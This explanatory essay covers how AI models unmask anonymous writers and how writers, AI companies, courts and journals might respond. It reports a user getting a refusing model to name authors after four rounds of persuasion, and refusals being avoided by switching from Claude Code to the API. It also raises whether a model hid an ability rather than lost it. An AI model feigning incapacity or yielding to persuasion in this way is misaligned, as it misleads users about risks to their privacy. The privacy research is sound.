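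The best program tested correctly attributed about 80% of undisguised samples, even with 40 candidates. Accuracy fell to roughly chance on the disguised passages. Up to 67% of the imitations succeeded, depending on the program.

These results probably overstated how well disguise works. The programs had learned from people's essays and reports, and the undisguised test samples came from the same documents, often on the same subjects, while the disguised passages were about something new. In *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026) therefore repeated the test with a control group, who described their neighbourhood without disguising their writing. Juola is the computer scientist who tested the Galbraith novel. The table shows how often the program picked the right author.

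| Disguise | 10 candidates | 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 30% |
| Writer's own disguise | 14% | 4% |
| Imitation of McCarthy | 22% | not tested |
| Translation into Japanese and back | 24% | 20% |
| Translation into German and back | 27% | 23% |
| Guessing | 10% | 5% |

Even with undisguised writing, the program picked the right person from ten candidates only 37% of the time, so the change of subject may have caused much of the effect measured in 2012. But disguise clearly helped too. Whether disguise works better than imitation is less certain, because only 27 people disguised their style and 17 imitated McCarthy, and imitation had worked better in 2012.

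An hour of rewriting can prevent a program that counts words and punctuation from identifying the author. It may be less effective against a current language model, which can also recognise a writer's arguments.

### Through Japanese and back

Round-trip translation requires no skill. The writer has software translate the text into another language and back, hoping to remove personal writing habits. Brennan and colleagues found that this often changed the meaning and hid the author only slightly.

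*Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023), a survey of methods for hiding authorship, reports that translating a text through one or two intermediate languages had little effect in early studies, so a later team used up to nine. In a restaurant review from *Fighting Authorship Linkability with Crowdsourcing* (2014), a line of customers still stretched "all the way down the block" after three languages but had become a "line at the bottom of the box" after nine. People paid to rewrite the reviews by hand hid the authors better and kept more of the meaning.

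Translation software has improved much since then. In the test by Wang and colleagues, which used Google's newer system, drastic changes in meaning were rare. However, one writer's misspelling "optomistic" remained after translation into German and back, and some short sentences came back word for word. A writer who always misspells the same word would still be easy to recognise. Better software should make fewer mistakes, but it may also preserve more of the author's style.

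A more practical danger is that an online translator receives the original text, which Wang and colleagues consider an unacceptable risk for a whistleblower hiding from a government or a large company. Chatbots carry the same risk. If Ruth pastes her first draft into one, the company that runs it may keep a record linking the draft to her account, which would be far better evidence against her than any similarity of style.

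Software that runs on the writer's own computer avoids this problem, but it has been hard to maintain. Anonymouth, from 2012, analysed a draft and listed words to use more or less often. Nobody maintains it now, and it is almost unusable on current operating systems. Wang and colleagues found no maintained tool that people without technical skills could use. Later research software includes JAMDEC, which uses small language models to produce many versions of a text and then filters out the unsuitable ones.

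### What AI rewriting leaves behind

Most people who want to disguise their writing quickly would now ask a general-purpose AI model to rewrite it. To test how well this works, Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts from their study, with instructions to make the style less identifiable and keep the content. It produced two versions of each text. Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 then tried to name the authors from memory. The table shows the percentage they got right, averaged over the two versions.

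| Texts | Opus 5.5, original | Opus 5.5, rewritten | Argon, original | Argon, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own reviews | 41.2 | 15.6 | 40.7 | 14.9 |
| Reddit comments | 16.8 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Signed journal reviews | 20.8 | 14.8 | 23.5 | 15.2 |
| Stories | 20.1 | 16.4 | 18.6 | 15.8 |
| Papers | 34.7 | 31.4 | 31.7 | 25.0 |

Rewriting made authors harder to identify in every case, but the effect was large only for the researchers' own reviews. Six people wrote those reviews, and two of them wrote most of the ordinary ones, so the large effect may not be typical of reviewers.

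The models still identified authors so often because the rewriting was meant to keep the content. A rewritten story has the same plot and characters, and a rewritten paper has the same methods, data and references. Rewriting also helped Opus 5.5 least with these two kinds of text. A rewritten journal review may still recommend the reviewer's own papers. The subject of a Reddit comment often matters less and its wording more, but the commenter's opinions and experiences also survive rewriting.

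Rewriting did the least to hide famous writers. Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 32 of the 34 stories by writers very familiar to it, and still attributed an average of 27.5 correctly after the stories were rewritten.

Desai and colleagues didn't test the rewritten texts on Fable 5.2, the strongest model in their study. It named the right user for 31% of the original Reddit comments. If rewriting reduced that rate by the same proportion as for Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 would still name the right user for about 19%, a higher rate than Opus 5.5 achieved on the originals. A writer who adopted this defence in September could have lost all of its benefit when the next model came out in November.

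Ruth could rewrite the style in minutes. She could also leave out her favourite inquiry report, the anecdote about the failed pump and anything else she has used on her blog. But an essay that accuses water companies of hiding the state of their treatment works needs evidence, and few people have the evidence she has. The premise that she can't easily remove the traces is therefore weak for her punctuation and phrasing, but much stronger for her inside knowledge.

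### Rewriting with the attacker's advice

Writers can hide their identity more effectively if they know which features of their writing identify them. Zhang and Zhang's agent for identifying journalists compares an article with a journalist's earlier work and lists the features that contributed most to the match. It then suggests changes based on those features, such as varying the sentence length, replacing characteristic words or reordering the argument. The author can make the changes by hand or have a model rewrite the article.

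| Defence | Recognising one journalist's articles (F1) | Right author among the top three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.827 | 15.6% |
| Ordinary AI paraphrase | 0.762 | 3.5% |
| Guided rewriting | 0.561 | 1.2% |

Guessing would score about 0.5 in the middle column, so guided rewriting removed most of the agent's advantage. The ordinary paraphrase removed much less of it because it often kept the sentence structure and the broader phrasing.

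The same agent gave the advice and tried to identify the author, which weakens the test because another program might rely on features the agent had ignored. The agent also used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Zhang and Zhang checked that the meaning had survived by comparing embeddings of the two versions, but this method can easily miss a changed figure or a missing "not", so Ruth would have to read every sentence herself.

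Other researchers have tried to change style more deliberately than a plain paraphrase does. *I Am No One* (2026) proposes style-aware paraphrasing to make texts anonymous. Nguyen and colleagues describe earlier tools, including ALISON, which replaces characteristic sequences in the text, and StyleRemix, which combines small additions to a model, each trained on one aspect of style. According to *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, KiP trains a language model to balance privacy, meaning and fluency, which are much the same goals as Ruth's. Researchers have also studied generating text with differential privacy, which adds random changes to set a mathematical limit on what the result can reveal.

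*Occluded Oculus* (2026) uses a small model on the writer's own computer, so the writer doesn't have to send the text to a company. The model invents a person with a background and a way of speaking, rewrites the text in that person's voice, and can then repeat the process with another invented person. The invented person can be almost anyone whose style differs enough from that of the original text. But the model may add idioms and cultural references to suit the character, which is risky in an essay that has to be factually accurate.

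Someone who already suspects a particular author may be able to undo part of a disguise. Nguyen and colleagues had language models alternately disguise a text and imitate its author, and over several rounds the imitation restored some of the original style. But a model that can imitate an author's style can also impose it on somebody else's text, so a resemblance to Ruth's writing restored this way would be poor evidence that she wrote the essay.

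### If everyone wrote like Kelsey Piper

The blogger whose old college essays no model could recognise has cheerfully proposed that anonymous writers ask an AI model to rephrase their texts in the style of Kelsey Piper, the journalist whom Claude identified from 125 words. If enough people did so, the style would no longer identify the writer, and Piper could plausibly deny writing anything she published anonymously.

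The technique is easy to use. In *Hijacking Text Heritage*, Dilworth (2026) shows that Kagi Translate, a commercial translation service, accepts "George Orwell" as a target language. Models can also imitate some living people, as Opus 5.5 did with Reddit users.

But a shared style hides a writer only among the people who use it. If 12 people follow the proposal and Ruth is the only one who knows about sewage treatment, she gains very little. A reader of the proposal similarly objected that the blogger's stories about family life would be recognisable in any style.

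The proposal could also be unpleasant for Piper. Until the practice became well known, models and readers would credit her with thousands of texts she never wrote, including some she would find repellent. Imitating a dead author such as Orwell would be better, because he can't lose a job over texts attributed to him. A plain style that belongs to nobody would be better still, such as the default style of a popular chatbot, which millions of people already share.

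### Letting the machine write it

Texts that seem to be entirely AI-written are the hardest to attribute. The six models Desai and colleagues tested each identified the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of the signed journal reviews that a detector had classified as AI-generated. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 24% of the reviews classified as mixed and 45% of those classified as human.

When Argon rewrote journal reviews that the detector had not classified as AI-generated, Opus 5.5 still named the reviewer for about 25% of them, down from 36%. Having a chatbot rewrite a review therefore doesn't necessarily bring the risk down to 4%. Opus 5.5 named only 2% of the reviewers whose original texts the detector had classified as AI-generated. AI may have supplied many of the opinions in those reviews as well as the wording, leaving little of the reviewer to recognise. The reviewers may also have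 been less well known. Ruth can't rely on a chatbot to supply the opinions in her text, because it lacks her knowledge of the treatment works.

A writer who relies on AI also gives up their voice. Ruth's anger and dry jokes may be why people read 1,500 words about filters, and a smooth summary of the same facts might persuade nobody.

Readers can also often tell when AI has reworded a text. Fable 5.2 detected AI prose in 81% of a sample of texts that combined a person's ideas with AI wording, though some of these were only lightly edited. It correctly attributed the ideas to a person in 99% of them. A critic of the essay could therefore show fairly easily that AI had worked on it, and many readers would then assume that AI had invented the accusations.

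Such suspicions are hard to answer under a pseudonym. In May 2026, the writer who went on to win the Commonwealth Short Story Prize was accused of using AI, and the literary magazine Granta, which had published the story, asked Claude whether the accusation was true. The writer was later cleared. An author accused of this can show drafts and notes or answer questions in person, but Ruth could hardly do any of this without revealing her identity.

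Some publications and institutions also forbid using AI. The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld refuses stories written with the help of AI. In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health banned reviewers of grant applications from using AI to write their reviews, mainly because they would have to share confidential material with an AI company. A reviewer who uses a chatbot to disguise their style from an applicant breaks this rule, and may get into more trouble for that than for the review itself.

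### Deleting, separating and publishing less

Deleting old posts can't remove anything from a model that has already learned from them. It may help against future models, but AI companies can keep using earlier copies, and other people may have quoted or archived the posts. Deletion is more useful against an investigator who searches the web for writing samples or personal facts. Ruth, a water engineer, would have to delete her blog of eight years well before she publishes the essay, because her manager would probably notice if it disappeared the week after.

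There is better evidence for keeping topics apart. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, people became fairly hard to identify when they just wrote about their neighbourhood instead of their usual subjects. On Reddit, Fable 5.2 almost never recognised users who had posted nothing in the same community during the year the researchers counted. But some of those users may have posted little elsewhere, which would make them hard to recognise in any community. A new topic doesn't always help, as Patrick Stevens found when Claude recognised his paragraphs about jiu-jitsu.

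This precaution suits someone like Sam Okafor, the C++ programmer with a complaint about his landlord. He can leave out programming jokes and comparisons with software without weakening his complaint. It doesn't help Ruth, because her secret concerns the one subject she is publicly known for. To keep the topics apart, she would have had to decide not to blog about water eight years before she had any reason to.

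Publishing little under one's own name is the most reliable defence against being named from memory, because the model has almost nothing to recall. But freelance journalists, young academics and consultants need people to find their work, and most of them will never have a secret important enough to justify giving that up. One reader of the proposal about Piper's style suggested that young people could write only anonymously from the start. Even that might fail if their writing as a whole contains enough personal details for a later model to identify them.

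Staying out of public view does less to protect employees from their employer, who already has samples of their writing. Brennan and colleagues illustrated this in 2012 with an invented worker called Alice, who publishes an anonymous letter about abuses at her company. Her boss collects 6,500 words by each of his roughly 100 employees from reports and emails on the company's computers, and compares them with the letter.

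## What AI companies, courts and peer review do about unmasking

Ruth's manager can use a model to identify T. Marsh only if the model answers. AI companies can train their models to refuse such requests, but so far the models rarely refuse.

### When a model declines

In the study by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused more often than the other models, but for fewer than 2% of the texts. Fable 5.2 also answered "anonymous" for 151 texts, usually because it found too little evidence. Only 50 of its 162 written refusals and "anonymous" answers mentioned privacy or the danger of naming the wrong person.

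These figures come from the API. Through Claude Code, the same model gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments, compared with 14 through the API. The researchers then compared the two routes on 500 signed journal reviews and 500 Reddit comments, asking about each text once with the study's detailed instructions and once with a plain question. The table shows how Fable 5.2 responded, out of 500.

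| Texts and question | Route | Named someone | Named the right person | Refused | Said it couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, detailed | API | 442 | 134 | 14 | 28 |
| Reviews, detailed | Claude Code | 184 | 97 | 268 | 32 |
| Reviews, plain | API | 294 | 128 | 22 | 168 |
| Reviews, plain | Claude Code | 64 | 47 | 205 | 218 |
| Reddit, detailed | API | 480 | 181 | 16 | 2 |
| Reddit, detailed | Claude Code | 291 | 145 | 199 | 9 |
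| Reddit, plain | API | 296 | 157 | 77 | 126 |
| Reddit, plain | Claude Code | 34 | 22 | 443 | 23 |

When the researchers asked the plain question about Reddit comments, the model correctly named 157 users through the API but only 22 through Claude Code. Refusals can therefore protect most of the people a model would otherwise expose. But anyone refused by Claude Code can ask the same model the same question through the API. It's unclear why the two routes differ so much, since the researchers had replaced Claude Code's standard instructions with their own, switched off its tools and removed the account holder's email address.

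In 422 of the 443 refusals in the last row, the model cited the harm of attributing a comment to the wrong person, and in only six it cited privacy. If the risk of error is the model's real reason, it's a poor basis for protecting writers, because it weakens as models get better at finding the right name. The model mentioned the reviewer's anonymity or privacy more often when it refused requests about peer reviews.

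### Did Opus 4.8 forget, or keep quiet?

In May 2026, people who had tested whether Claude Opus 4.7 could identify them from their writing repeated the test with Opus 4.8. One blogger with a small readership, whom 4.7 had recognised, reported that 4.8 refused much more often and never guessed the right name when it did answer. Another writer needed four rounds of persuasion before 4.8 gave any names, and the first 20 were all wrong. Opus 4.7 had answered the same request correctly without objecting. Yet 4.8 had earlier recognised the same writer from 500 words of an unpublished post with the most obvious clues removed.

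Anthropic might have trained the model to be reluctant, or later training might have damaged the ability by accident. Users couldn't tell which, because a wrong name looks the same either way. Chance may also have played a part, since different people had got quite different results even from 4.7. One user suggested a test for models whose developers publish versions from before and after the training that turns them into assistants. If the earlier version recognised a writer and the later one didn't, that training would be responsible. Outsiders can't run this test on Claude. By September, Opus 5.5 could name who wrote almost half of the ICML reviews, so if 4.8 had lost the ability, a later model regained it.

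One reason for models to refuse to identify authors is that an official in a dictatorship could ask who wrote an illegal pamphlet. The argument against refusal is that people need to know what models can do. Techdirt quotes Kelsey Piper as saying of anonymous writers that "more than anything, I don't want them to be surprised". Ruth could test whether a model can identify her from her essay before she publishes it, but not if the model refuses everyone because it can't tell an author from an author's employer.

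These aims conflict less if the model refuses openly and the company publishes how well the model could have answered. A false claim that it can't identify the author is much worse, because it would give Ruth false reassurance, and a wrong name offered to keep up the pretence could get one of her colleagues into trouble.

AI companies have been stricter about identifying people from faces and voices than from writing. When OpenAI let GPT-4 read images in 2023, it trained the model not to identify people from photographs, and reported that the model refused more than 98% of such requests in internal tests. It later trained GPT-4o not to identify speakers by their voices. Anthropic has told developers that Claude won't name people in images. For writing, companies have relied more on general privacy clauses. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025, for example, forbids attempts to compromise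 other people's privacy, including by profiling them or distributing their private information without permission.

Such a clause arguably covers Ruth's manager. It is harder to enforce than a rule about faces, because a historian with an unsigned pamphlet from 1790 or an editor who suspects plagiarism may ask the same question. Desai and colleagues told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publication, and suggest that models refuse more often as one way to reduce the risk.

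That would not bind anyone who runs a downloadable model. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* tested two such models on the researchers' own equipment and argues that restricting particular models can't solve the problem, because the clues are in the text. For now, though, refusals by the leading companies could protect people whom only the strongest models recognise, possibly including Ruth.

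### Making a website reveal a name

In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets in Ohio opposing a school tax, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The state fined her $100 for leaving off her name. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down the law and held that the First Amendment protects an author's decision to remain anonymous. The ruling limits what the government can do, but it doesn't stop a neighbour from recognising who wrote a leaflet and telling others.

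Disputes about online pseudonyms usually begin when a person or company sues an unknown "John Doe" for defamation and asks a court to make a website reveal who that is. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a software company wanted the name of someone who had criticised it on a Yahoo message board. A New Jersey appeals court said that a company in this position must do four things:

1. Try to notify the writer, for instance on the same message board, and allow time for a reply.
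2. Identify the exact statements it objects to.
3. Show that it has a valid legal claim.
4. Produce evidence for each part of that claim.

The court then weighs the writer's right to anonymity against the strength of the case and the need to reveal the name. Dendrite lost because it couldn't show that the posts had harmed it.

In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), which concerned insults about a town councillor, Delaware's Supreme Court kept the notice and the demand for evidence but dropped the separate weighing. The councillor had to produce enough evidence to survive a request for judgment before trial, except on points he couldn't prove without knowing who the writer was. He failed too, because no reasonable reader would have taken the insults as fact.

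Tests like these would give Ruth substantial protection in an American court. To get her name from the website hosting the essay, her company would have to present evidence that her claims about the treatment works were false, which would be difficult if they were true. The company might do better to sue for breach of confidence, because the truth of a leaked document is not a defence to that claim.

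### Working out a name without a court

None of this applies if the manager pastes the essay into a chatbot and asks who wrote it. He doesn't need the website's records, so Ruth receives no notice and no judge asks about his evidence. He could even sue her by name based on the model's answer, without meeting the tests. His lawyers would need a reasonable basis for naming her, but once the case began, they could ask her under oath whether she wrote the essay.

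The First Amendment would limit any American law against unmasking writers. The Supreme Court has repeatedly protected people who publish true information they obtained lawfully. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), it overturned a damages award against a newspaper that had printed a rape victim's name from a police report. A legislature would need a very strong justification to forbid naming pseudonymous bloggers.

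The English High Court heard a case much closer to Ruth's. A serving detective wrote a blog called *NightJack* about police work, and it won the Orwell Prize in April 2009. When a Times journalist identified him, he asked the court to stop the newspaper from printing his name. The judge assumed that the journalist had worked out the name from public information. He refused the detective's request, holding that blogging is essentially a public activity and that the detective had no reasonable expectation of privacy about his identity. Even if the detective had such an expectation, the judge thought the public interest in knowing that a police officer had written the blog would probably outweigh it.

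It later emerged that the journalist had gained access to the detective's email account. The Times had not told the court, and in 2012 it agreed to pay the detective £42,500 in damages. The judge had therefore ruled as though the journalist had identified the detective by deduction, which was not how the investigation had begun. A model can now identify an author that way, from the published words alone. The ruling is from a single judge and a higher court could depart from it, but it suggests that Ruth couldn't easily stop a newspaper from printing a correct guess.

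The law can still limit retaliation after an author is identified. In Britain, an employer may not dismiss a worker for a whistleblowing disclosure that meets the legal conditions, however the employer found out who made it. Those conditions are stricter for a published essay than for a report to a regulator. Ruth would also have to prove that the essay was the reason for her dismissal.

### When an unsigned text is personal data

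European data protection law comes closer to regulating a model's guess about who wrote a text. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that the holder of the information or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, time and available technology. A text that nobody could realistically trace to its author in 2015 may therefore become personal data when a chatbot can trace it for a few cents.

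The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified the rule in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which didn't have the key linking codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) objected that the SRB hadn't told the commenters it would share their comments with Deloitte.

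The court decided three relevant points. First, a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it, so the comments were about their authors whatever else they discussed. Second, text without a name may be personal data for the agency, which holds the key, but not for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify the authors. Third, the duty to inform people of who will receive their data depends on whether the organisation collecting it can identify them, so the agency couldn't rely on Deloitte not knowing who they were.

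The court wasn't considering language models, but under its second point, a complaint by Helen Marlow, the columnist, would probably be personal data for anyone with a good chatbot. The same complaint by Irene Tabb, who has hardly published anything, might not be. Oddly, the recipient would have to know who wrote the text to know whether the law applied. It's also unsettled how reliable a guess must be to make someone identifiable. A model that is right a quarter of the time might not be enough by itself, but it could be once a manager can check its suggestion against personnel files.

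If the GDPR or Britain's similar law applies, the manager needs a lawful reason to investigate Ruth, must normally tell her that he holds the data, and must take reasonable steps to keep it accurate. Attaching her name to an essay she didn't write could break the accuracy rule. Someone who asks out of private curiosity is exempt, and journalists have wide exemptions.

*Dendrite* and *Cahill* regulate only forced disclosure, but European law also covers some other ways of identifying an author. The difference may be small in practice. Ruth can complain to a regulator only if she finds out what her manager did, and she may not, because he can type the question on his own phone.

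### What anonymity does for peer review

Scientific journals and conferences can set stricter rules than a legislature because they decide who sees which text. Many use double-blind review, in which reviewers don't know who wrote a paper and the authors don't know who reviewed it. This is meant to stop reviewers from favouring famous names and universities, and it lets them criticise a paper without fear that its authors might later harm their careers.

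*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* tested both models and 20 graduate researchers on picking an author from five names. The researchers were right only 11% of the time, below the 20% expected from random guessing, so the comparison probably makes the models look better than they are. A more useful finding is that the models narrowed down junior authors about as well as senior ones. The paper concludes that double-blind review makes authors less likely to be recognized but doesn't guarantee anonymity, and it recommends that conferences revise their policies.

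Reviewers who are identified risk retaliation. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, notes that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the reviewing, nearly always without pay. They also have the most to lose if a senior author takes offence. These junior reviewers may be somewhat harder to identify. Desai and colleagues collected reviews from six people they knew, and Opus 5.5 identified the reviewer in 66% of the ordinary reviews by the two most senior people and 23% of those by the other four. Six people are too few to establish that seniority makes a difference, and in the much larger ICML collection, a reviewer's number of papers hardly affected how often the reviewer was identified.

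一水 (2026) adds, in a Chinese report on the study titled *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁*, that a wrong guess would put the blame on a researcher who had nothing to do with the paper.

### What journals and conferences could change

Desai and colleagues published their results on 24 November 2026, so no large conference has yet had time to complete a round of reviewing under rules designed to address them. The simplest response would be to forbid authors to ask a model who reviewed their paper, but experience with a related ban is discouraging. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík 2026) reports on an experiment at ICML 2026, which had more than 17,000 reviewers. Some reviewers were forbidden to use a language model at all, while others could use one for limited help. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the complete ban admitted to using one anyway, and 36.5%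 of the others admitted to at least one forbidden use. Only 1,486 people responded, so the true rates could be different. Authors who use a model at home to identify a reviewer would be even harder to catch.

A second option is to have reviewers sign their reviews, as some journals already do. Models would then have no anonymous reviewers to identify, but signing exposes every junior reviewer, when a model would have identified only some of them. In a randomised trial at the British Medical Journal in 1999, signing made no important difference to the quality of reviews, but 35% of the people asked to sign declined to review, compared with 23% of those who could stay anonymous. Conferences would struggle with more refusals because they need so many reviewers. According to Verma, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000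 papers and needed a programme committee of 28,000.

Conferences could also limit who reads the reviews. Some post them online without names, so anyone can run thousands of them through a model to identify the reviewers. Keeping reviews private would prevent that, but the rejected author, who has the strongest motive to retaliate, would still receive them. An editor could instead send the author a summary of all the reviews, which would hide each reviewer's wording and perhaps who raised which objection. However, editors would have more work, and authors would find it harder to answer criticism they had seen only in outline.

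The fourth possibility is for the journal to rewrite every review in one standard style. This works better than leaving the rewriting to individual reviewers, because nobody stands out for disguising their style. The journal could also remove requests to cite the reviewer's own papers, or have the editor make them. However, the rewriting tests suggest that many well-known reviewers would still be recognisable by their arguments. Reviewers would also have to approve the new versions, in case the software had changed "the proof fails" to "the proof could be clearer".

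Journals could go further and replace some reviewers with AI. AAAI-26 added a clearly labelled AI review to the human ones for each of the 22,977 papers it sent for full review. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found AI reviews better than human ones on every measure they could construct, even when the human reviewers were well-paid experts. They also cite two smaller comparisons. In one, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT about 119 articles at BMJ Open. In the other, two editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher than human ones on five of seven criteria.

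An AI reviewer has no career to protect from retaliation, but it may identify who wrote a paper, as Fable 5.2 did for nearly half of the new papers on language technology. King and Worthington mention the concern that models learn from people to favour authors with prestigious employers or famous names. Removing names from a paper won't prevent this bias if the reviewer can still identify who wrote it.

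Conferences have fewer options for reviews that already exist. Reviewers wrote them under a promise of anonymity, often years before anyone could have foreseen these models. Conferences can't take back the copies they sent to authors, but they can delete their own files or restrict access to them, and remove reviews they have posted online.
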